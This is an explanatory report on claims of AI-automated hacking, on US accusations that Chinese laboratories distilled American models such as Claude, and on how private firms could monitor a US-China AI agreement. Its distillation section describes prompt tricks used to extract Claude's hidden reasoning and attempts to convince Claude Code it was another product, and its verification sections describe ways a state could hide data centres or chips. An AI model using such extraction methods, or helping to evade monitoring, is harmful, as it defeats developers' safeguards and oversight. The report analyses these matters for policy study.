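Google also reports that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage. Outsiders can't inspect that system, but they can compare the claim with other firms' findings. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have each described Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX, a similar system that is freely available, and on 13 November the FBI warned American organisations about it. These findings make Google's claim more plausible, but they don't show that the group it described exists.

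Google said this was the first time it had seen hackers automate both the search for flaws and the attacks with no human involved. Anthropic had already reported in September that a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, ran agents that found and exploited flaws in live websites without supervision. The two claims may not conflict, since Google was describing only what its own analysts had seen and may have meant a more complete form of automation. Neither company has published enough for outsiders to compare Google's files with Anthropic's logs and determine which case came first.

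## The distillation accusations, from company finding to government advisory

In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models. AI developers had been making much the same accusation since February, based on customer records that outsiders can't inspect.

The alleged method is distillation. Originally, this meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to each possible answer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't expose enough information to do this. The term now mostly means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model to reproduce them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper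 versions.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how a rival can also have the stronger model write practice problems, clean up training data, or grade a weaker model's attempts as it learns by trial and error. Rivals most want the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, so many American developers hide it.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training a model on another model's reasoning with training it on answers alone. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small open model, initially solved under 1% of a set of school maths problems. Training it on questions and answers raised this to 3%, while training it on the worked reasoning of GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On a harder set, answers alone raised its score from 1% to 11%, and reasoning raised it only to between 12% and 16%. The benefit therefore varies a lot with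 the task, and results from a model this small are a poor guide to what a large laboratory would gain.

### From rumours to a letter about Alibaba

Suspicion fell first on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap reasoning model R1 shook stock markets in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that rumours of distillation had circulated since the company released an earlier model, V3, in December 2024. OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence.

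The companies disclosed much more in February 2026. OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' committee on China, and Toner (2026) cited this letter, among other disclosures, to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract Gemini's reasoning but did not name who sent them. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

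The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) opened by calling them "China-backed", which is a claim about their sponsor rather than their location. The article added that the accusation could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing.

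On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports the letter's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is apparently more exchanges than the three companies Anthropic accused in February had generated combined.

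### How Anthropic links accounts to a laboratory

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories reach it through resellers known as "transfer stations". These run thousands of accounts under false identities and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic first has to show that the requests are for training. A single request to analyse some data looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Requests that try to extract Claude's reasoning are more incriminating. One laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different trick to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and then used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign. Claude gives customers a coded reference to its reasoning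 instead of the reasoning itself, but Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

Anthropic then has to work out who is behind the accounts. In February it said it had matched internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata. It said it had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against the company's published product plans. It also said other companies had seen the same actors on their own services, but did not say which companies or in which cases.

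Anthropic went further in its September report, which came out soon after the agencies' advisory. It named seven laboratories and said it had attributed the campaigns with high confidence.

| Company | Anthropic's count in February or June | Anthropic's count in September | Rough daily average in September's count | Named by the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million | Yes |
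| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Yes |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | No |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | | Yes |
| SenseTime | None | No figure | | No |
| StepFun | None | Not named | | Yes |

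The counts are all minimums and cover different periods, and Alibaba's two overlap, so they can't be added up. They also measure exchanges, not all of which became training data. Alibaba used Claude to help build its own software, for example. Moonshot was passing on questions from customers who thought they were talking to its Kimi model, and it saved at least some of Claude's replies for training. Anthropic also found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, but it did not explain how it had divided up the traffic. SCSP is a Washington think tank that favours action against distillation, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* still labels the companies' counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

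SenseTime's case shows that a developer may see little of how others distill its models. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such sales leave no trace on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic presumably found out because SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts.

### The advisory of 8 September

The NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns on 8 September 2026. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

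For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models involved, the rough dates, and the skills each company was after. The lists are detailed, but they include no account records or samples of training data, and the agencies don't explain how they know. The only document they cite there is DeepSeek's technical report, in which the company claims to have trained V3 for $5.6 million. They call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in the report that the figure covered only the final training run.

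The agencies also don't say which of these findings came from the companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies point to industry disclosures about the proxy networks. The agencies also repeat that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had published in February. Other details had not appeared in Anthropic's public reports, such as MiniMax's attempts to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product, and the accusation against StepFun. The agencies may have their own intelligence, or developers may have told them more in private than they published. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the advisory independently confirms Anthropic's findings and how much repeats them.

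The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld read the phrase as an inference and found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed or coordinated the work. The claim is also modest, because awareness is far short of ordering the work, and Chinese officials almost certainly knew of the accusations by September from the news.

Anthropic's September report gives some reason to doubt that Chinese officials knew the details. The requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude included surveillance videos of a man in Chengdu, from a user Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded work on a Chinese police database. If the Chinese government had known its companies were sending such material to an American firm, it would presumably have stopped them.

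### Models that did not exist yet

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes two models released after that period, OpenAI's GPT-5 (7 August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025). It also includes Claude 3.7 (February 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). The original V3 came out in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, so neither could have been trained on outputs from any of these four models. Of the models listed, only the GPT-4 family was released early enough to have been used for the original versions.

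The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept the old names when it updated its models. Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, discusses an R1 update from late May 2025, which could have drawn on Claude 3.7. DeepSeek kept updating V3 until late that year, so the last of those updates could have drawn on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If so, however, the campaign would have continued well past mid-2025, and GPT-5 still came too late for either version of R1. The agencies also date R1 to early 2025, before the May update.

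The agencies do not appear to have explained the mismatch publicly. The most likely cause is careless editing, perhaps someone attaching a list of models from late 2025 to an earlier period. Even so, DeepSeek may well have distilled GPT-4o in 2024. But the mismatched statement is one of the few in the advisory that the public can check, and three agencies approved it, which is a reason to be less sure of the statements outsiders can't check.

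The claim about Moonshot is also doubtful. The agencies say it took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to *LLM knowledge cutoff dates* (2026), and restrictions began three days later. Kimi K3 was out by 23 July, so Moonshot had about six weeks at most to collect the data, train on it and release the model. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Anthropic's report doesn't support the agencies either. It says that just one distillation case involved its most powerful models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up. Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts or reached the model through a cloud company, where Anthropic might not have seen it, but the agencies don't say it did either.

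American officials had already accused Moonshot of IP theft over Kimi K3 in July. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the charge and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic used its first accusation to defend export controls on advanced chips. Some people had taken China's rapid progress as evidence that the controls weren't working. Anthropic replied that this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale requires advanced chips.

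The second step of this argument is weak. CNAS, which also favours controls, points out that distillation lets Chinese developers use fewer of their scarce chips because American computers generate the data. A better argument for the controls is that distillation can't replace the trial-and-error training that a laboratory must run on its own chips. Lambert makes a version of this argument, and thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation. The argument is strongest if distillation matters less than Anthropic says.

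Anthropic also has money at stake, because Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, at prices it can't easily match. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, noted that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, so Anthropic was asking the government for protection it didn't yet have. Her article also linked the dispute to Anthropic's planned sale of shares, since investors want to know whether competitors can copy its product. Anthropic therefore has a motive to blame somebody, but also a motive to keep quiet, since a company about to sell shares does not obviously benefit from announcing that a rival took 151 million exchanges from it.

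The advisory was also part of a wider campaign. SecureWorld notes that it refers to the April memo, which had already committed the administration to acting against distillation.

### Why the accusations are probably sound

Despite the advisory's flaws, Chinese laboratories have very probably distilled American models on a large scale. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which compete with one another, have all reported distillation, though Google did not name the culprits. Anthropic described Moonshot's and DeepSeek's methods in enough detail that the two companies' customers, or a Chinese regulator with access to their servers, could disprove the descriptions if they were false.

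There is also evidence from China. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how to distill models, including against the owner's wishes. CNAS cites Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must break their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's reasoning, although a model could also learn to do it from text on the internet.

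CNAS also argues that these companies face fierce competition at home and wouldn't pay for distillation if it didn't work. This shows that the companies think it works, though they could have spent a little money on it without being sure.

### How much distillation contributes

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Independent estimates put it well below that.

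Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. On that basis, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, enough to improve a model noticeably. The Allen Institute's own Olmo 3 had used 20 billion at a comparable stage. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, which may be a slight overstatement. On the same assumption they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated that R1's whole set of worked examples had 6.4 billion. But DeepSeek used some of the exchanges for other purposes, such as finding politically safe answers to questions about dissidents.

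Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tried to estimate the saving in computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. From rather patchy evidence, Epoch AI guessed that distillation makes a laboratory's computing several times more efficient. If "several" means three, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about 3.3 times:

10 / 3 ≈ 3.3

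That helps a lot, but the laboratory would still be far behind. Small student models also lose much of the original's ability. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, into a model with 32 billion, the score on a hard maths test fell only from 80% to 73%, but a student with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

Distillation may be getting less important. Lambert wrote in August that it mainly helps at an early stage of training, when a model learns from worked examples, and that more and more of the final performance comes from reinforcement learning. A rival's answers are little use in reinforcement learning because the model has to learn by trial and error from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, takes the same view, and adds that Zyphra trains on other models' output because hiring people to write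 the data is slow and expensive. Anthropic disagrees, and says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected, but it gives no figures in its report.

Progress on benchmarks can't settle this. According to SCSP, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about 3 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index in January 2025 and by about 9 that November, although the agencies date much of the distillation to that year. Without distillation, the gap might have grown even more. CNAS says that measuring the effect properly would mean training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It thinks governments should act anyway, which is reasonable as policy but doesn't justify calling distillation the core.

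### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese AI companies. The article does not specify the countermeasures or quote any response to the claims about fake accounts and stolen cards.

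The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, and at least one has. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. But Thinking Machines could do so legally, because Moonshot publishes its model for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids all access from China.

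The charge of a double standard is stronger on terms of service. American developers generally forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, but Lambert says that academics and small companies stopped worrying about this rule in 2024, and that nobody had taken action against them. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* adds that the term is hard to apply. A team might use GPT to help train a program that reads scanned documents, then train a new model on the text that program extracts. It isn't clear whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT.

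A commentary from Fudan University interprets the April memo as an attempt to keep the world's access to advanced AI in line with American interests. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* takes a calmer view and predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, mostly for the smaller independent labs.

### What the government did

In the April memo, the government promised to tell American developers about distillation attempts, help them coordinate, and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Lawfare, a site on national security law, called the memo "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry Chinese laboratories, and Anthropic's figures for May to July suggest that Lawfare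 was right.

Government policy also affected foreign customers of American companies. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that restrictions on Fable 5 began two days after Anthropic's June letter. Chen and Li, citing the Financial Times, say the administration had used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models for a time. The timing doesn't show that the letter caused the restrictions. Anthropic, which had lobbied for controls on other companies' chips, became subject to government controls on its own sales.

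In the September advisory, the agencies asked developers to do more to detect distillation and to share what they find. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that they also advised developers to quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. A warning would let the distiller switch to another account. SecureWorld points out that a large legitimate customer can look much like a distiller and would never learn that it was getting worse answers. The advisory exempts safety researchers and outside evaluators, who should be told, but a developer has to recognise them first.

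Better detection also won't stop laboratories from buying other people's conversations, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as much harder to block than direct attacks. Cloud companies are another gap, since Amazon, for instance, promises customers who use Claude through its service that it won't show their conversations to Anthropic.

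Sharing information is the obvious way to catch a laboratory that spreads its requests over several services. But, as with the government's feed of indicators, several accusations may then trace back to one company's logs. The agencies could reduce this problem by stating, for each laboratory they name, which company supplied the evidence and what the agencies found themselves.

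## What private firms could observe under an AI agreement

The three American agencies accused Chinese laboratories of copying American models, but they could not accuse China of breaking an agreement, because no agreement between the two countries covers distillation. The two countries have few agreements on AI, and those are new. Checking them would involve *monitoring*, which means collecting information on what the parties are doing, and *verification*, which means using that information to judge, under agreed rules, whether they comply. A satellite company can monitor a data centre without anyone's permission, but it can't verify anything until the parties have said what they forbid and who judges compliance.

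### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the plan for government talks on AI safety among the main results of the May meeting.

In September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, though the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,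 2026). The difference hardly matters in an announcement, but a treaty would need one definition of what its rules cover.

Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted as the visit ended that it had produced no formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts as saying that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

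US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

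The strongest commitment came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions "other safeguards" without describing them. Bessent's first statement is broader than his second, since it would cover a drone choosing its route.

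The Chinese account is much vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't mention a military rule. The two sides may well have agreed on one, since Xi and President Biden had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. But the public evidence for the new understanding comes from only one side.

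None of the published statements includes verification terms, such as inspections, data exchange or someone assigned to judge compliance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. The incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents.

### What researchers want them to agree

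Researchers have proposed agreements that would bind the United States and China much more tightly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want a coalition led by the two countries to halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to today's safe applications. The coalition would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research until developers could safely go further. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust one another.

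Others want to slow AI development without halting it, which they call "pacing". According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss the idea in their new dialogue. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use the threat of throttling China to get a deal that binds both.

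Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In Wagman's view, the two countries don't need to trust each other, but each needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained. That confidence has to come from evidence, some of which they might accept from private firms.

To monitor a limit on AI training, private firms would have to find out where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a forbidden run, and whether the resulting model is in use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on finding unauthorised data centres and training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers how to locate chips,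 show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and show that tests of a model are genuine. The understandings that Washington and Beijing have reached concern incidents and military decisions, so most of this work prepares for an agreement that doesn't exist yet.

### Methods that need no consent

Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for monitoring AI agreements, five of which governments can use without the cooperation of the country they suspect. Private firms can use these five too, but usually with less reach, because they can't tap a power grid or order a bank to hand over records.

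| Method | What a private firm could do without consent | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Photograph sites from space and look for heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Estimate consumption from visible equipment and public records | Mask the consumption, or build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Buy shipping records, where countries release them | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
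| Financial intelligence | Trace company owners and public contracts, but not bank transfers | Use shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Listen to insiders, but not protect them from their own state | Keep teams small and secret |

The first method has a good precedent. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-state body, used commercial satellite images to show new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. But tunnelling and drilling in a desert are easier to recognise than what is inside a building, and many ordinary businesses run large data centres.

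Wasil and colleagues suggest combining methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. How much this helps depends on whether one trick can defeat several of them. Suppose that satellites, energy estimates and customs records each have a 50% chance of missing a hidden data centre. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

But a data centre inside a power plant could fool both the satellite analyst, who sees a power plant, and the energy analyst, who expects a power plant to be hot and well connected to the grid. If the two methods always succeed or fail together, the chance of missing the site doubles to 25%. A state hiding a data centre will look for tricks like this.

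### Methods that need someone's permission

The other five methods need the cooperation of the state being monitored. Three are inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers. The remaining two would build tracking into chips to show their location or report forbidden uses. A private firm might do the work under contract, but the state would have to let it in or accept the chips.

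Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can watch the supply. Secret data centres are harder to find because developers can increasingly split one training run among many unremarkable sites. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave.

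Chips could also prove their location. Servers at known places would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could put a copy in a computer near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

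Chipmakers are private firms and could add such a feature without asking the countries that buy from them, but those countries could then buy other chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that they could.

To check what known chips are doing, Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of bookkeeping. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors confirm as many as they can, perhaps by running parts of them again, and the operator shows that the unconfirmed time is too short for a violation. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips reports on a 30-day month, and inspectors confirm 95% of it:

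10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours, of which 360,000 remain unconfirmed

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model. One site's remainder for a month is far too small for that, but its remainder over eight months would be enough, as would one month's remainder from eight such sites working together. The allowance for unconfirmed work therefore has to apply to a whole country over a long period, and only somebody with access to every site can add up the total.

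How close these methods are to being usable depends on the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, made pessimistic assumptions and still found that many agreements looked verifiable without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would need large investments in new infrastructure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025), a RAND paper on rules for large-scale AI, concluded that the research still needed significant progress before states could check compliance with confidence. Scher and Thiergart likewise judged that most of their methods needed years of development, but that physical access could often replace the missing technology. These conclusions are compatible because inspectors who can enter a building and count what is there need less advanced hardware.

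Chinese and Western researchers worked together on *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They sort verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that these vary in maturity. They aim to find arrangements that both countries would accept. Very little of this work covers what outsiders could learn if one country refused, which is when private firms would matter most.

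### Estimating a data centre from outside

Outsiders can find large data centres. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing a database of the biggest AI sites, based on satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements. It estimated each site's power largely from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat that has to be removed. The first version covered sites in the United States, where permits are public and companies often announce their plans. Satellites can photograph a site in Inner Mongolia just as easily, but analysts would have far fewer documents to check the pictures against.

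Heat can also reveal whether equipment is running. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, used an aircraft with a thermal camera to photograph the gas turbines that powered xAI's data centre in Memphis. The city's mayor had said that 15 of the 35 turbines were in use, but the group's public pictures showed heat coming from 33. The group could legally fly over the site, which no foreign firm could do in China, and satellites take coarser thermal pictures.

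Turning power into computing introduces much more error. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts when one counts its share of the servers, network and cooling. A site that uses 100 megawatts could therefore run about 71,000 of them:

100,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000

Researchers measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. If an agreement capped training runs at ten times that, 10^26, then 71,000 H100 chips would reach the cap in about 49 days. Each chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves around a third of that.

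Suppose the analyst's power estimate could be 25% too high or too low, and the operator might be using chips that do half as much computing per watt, roughly as Huawei's big 2025 systems did compared with Nvidia's. With 125 megawatts and the more efficient chips, the site would reach the cap in 39 days. With 75 megawatts and the less efficient ones, it would take about 130 days. An observer who saw the site running hot for two months could not tell whether the operator had broken the cap, even assuming the site was used only to train one model.

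Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations. If a country promised to build nothing above 100 megawatts, a private firm could be very sure that a 1,000-megawatt site broke the promise. Private estimates would be least useful for sites near the limit, where a mistake could also lead to a false accusation against a compliant country.

### Counting chips

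Private estimates of smuggled chips are even less precise. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess. The estimate was useful for arguing about export controls, because even the low figure showed that smuggling happened. But the range is too wide to help an inspector much in deciding whether China had enough undeclared chips for a forbidden training run.

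Court cases provide firmer numbers but cover only the smugglers who get caught. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million in Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or about 4% of the 140,000 that CNAS estimated for 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the scheme ran partly into 2025 and included attempted exports, but the gap gives some idea of how much the prosecuted cases might miss.

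Estimates of even a single company's chips can differ widely. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version made for sale to China. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis, an American firm that sells research on the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation. Both figures may be right, since a laboratory needs many more chips for experiments and customers than for one final training run. But DeepSeek had reason to publish the smaller number, and outsiders have no way to count the rest of its chips.

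Shipping records will also reveal less as China relies more on its own chips, because a chip made and installed in China never passes through foreign customs. In the AsiaOne report, Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, to China's effort to build up its own supply. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, so even an accurate map of where chips are would not show who was using them. The US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict such rentals.

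### What a released model reveals

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, any firm can download the model and test its abilities without a government's consent. A model offered only as an online service is harder to study, though a firm can still test it through an account. If an agreement banned the release of models that help to make biological weapons, private firms could check much of developers' compliance this way.

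A published model also gives some idea of how much computing went into it. A standard rule of thumb multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

We can compare this result with DeepSeek's figure for chip time. The main part of the training took about 2.7 million chip-hours, and the chips could have done nearly 10^25 operations in that time at their rated speed. The result implies that they ran at about a third of that speed, which is normal. So DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, and a carelessly invented figure would probably have stood out.

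But the published files show only the number of parameters, and the other two figures came from DeepSeek. If the company had trained the same model on twice as many tokens, it would have used twice the computing and published files of the same size. The better model that resulted might have revealed the extra computing, but developers also get better models by improving their methods or by training on answers from another company's model. Testing a model's abilities therefore sets only loose limits on how much computing its developer used to train it.

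Outsiders have also tried to use weights to tell where a model came from. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared a Huawei model, Pangu Pro, with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in their weights and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's work. Huawei denied it. The correlation is strong evidence only if unrelated models score much lower on the same test, just as shared malware is weak evidence of a common author if many groups use it. An agreement that required developers to declare the origin of their models would need a test with a known rate of false matches.

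### What leaves few traces

From outside, a data center training an AI model looks much like one answering customers' questions, since both use electricity and give off heat. Scher and Thiergart think that even an inspector on site would probably find it difficult to tell the two apart from measures such as power use if a capable state was trying to hide the difference. One solution they find promising is to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could send text to customers but could not exchange the much larger amounts of data that a big training run requires. Somebody would have to inspect the cables, so a private firm could not check this from outside either.

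Distributed training makes the problem worse, because sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. By the earlier calculation, 5,000 H100s use about 7 megawatts. Many factories and ordinary data centres use that much, so a satellite analyst would have far too many candidates to examine.

Models that a company keeps to itself are harder to detect than released ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. It let more than 50 outside experts test the model before the announcement, but firms it had not invited had nothing to examine until February 2023, when Microsoft opened a Bing chatbot that ran on GPT-4 without disclosing which model it used. A laboratory could use a model internally indefinitely to write its own code and design its next system. It would have no customers to notice what the model could do and no attackers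 misusing it through public accounts. The developer's own intelligence unit could see the activity in its logs, but the developer would be one of the organisations being monitored under an agreement.

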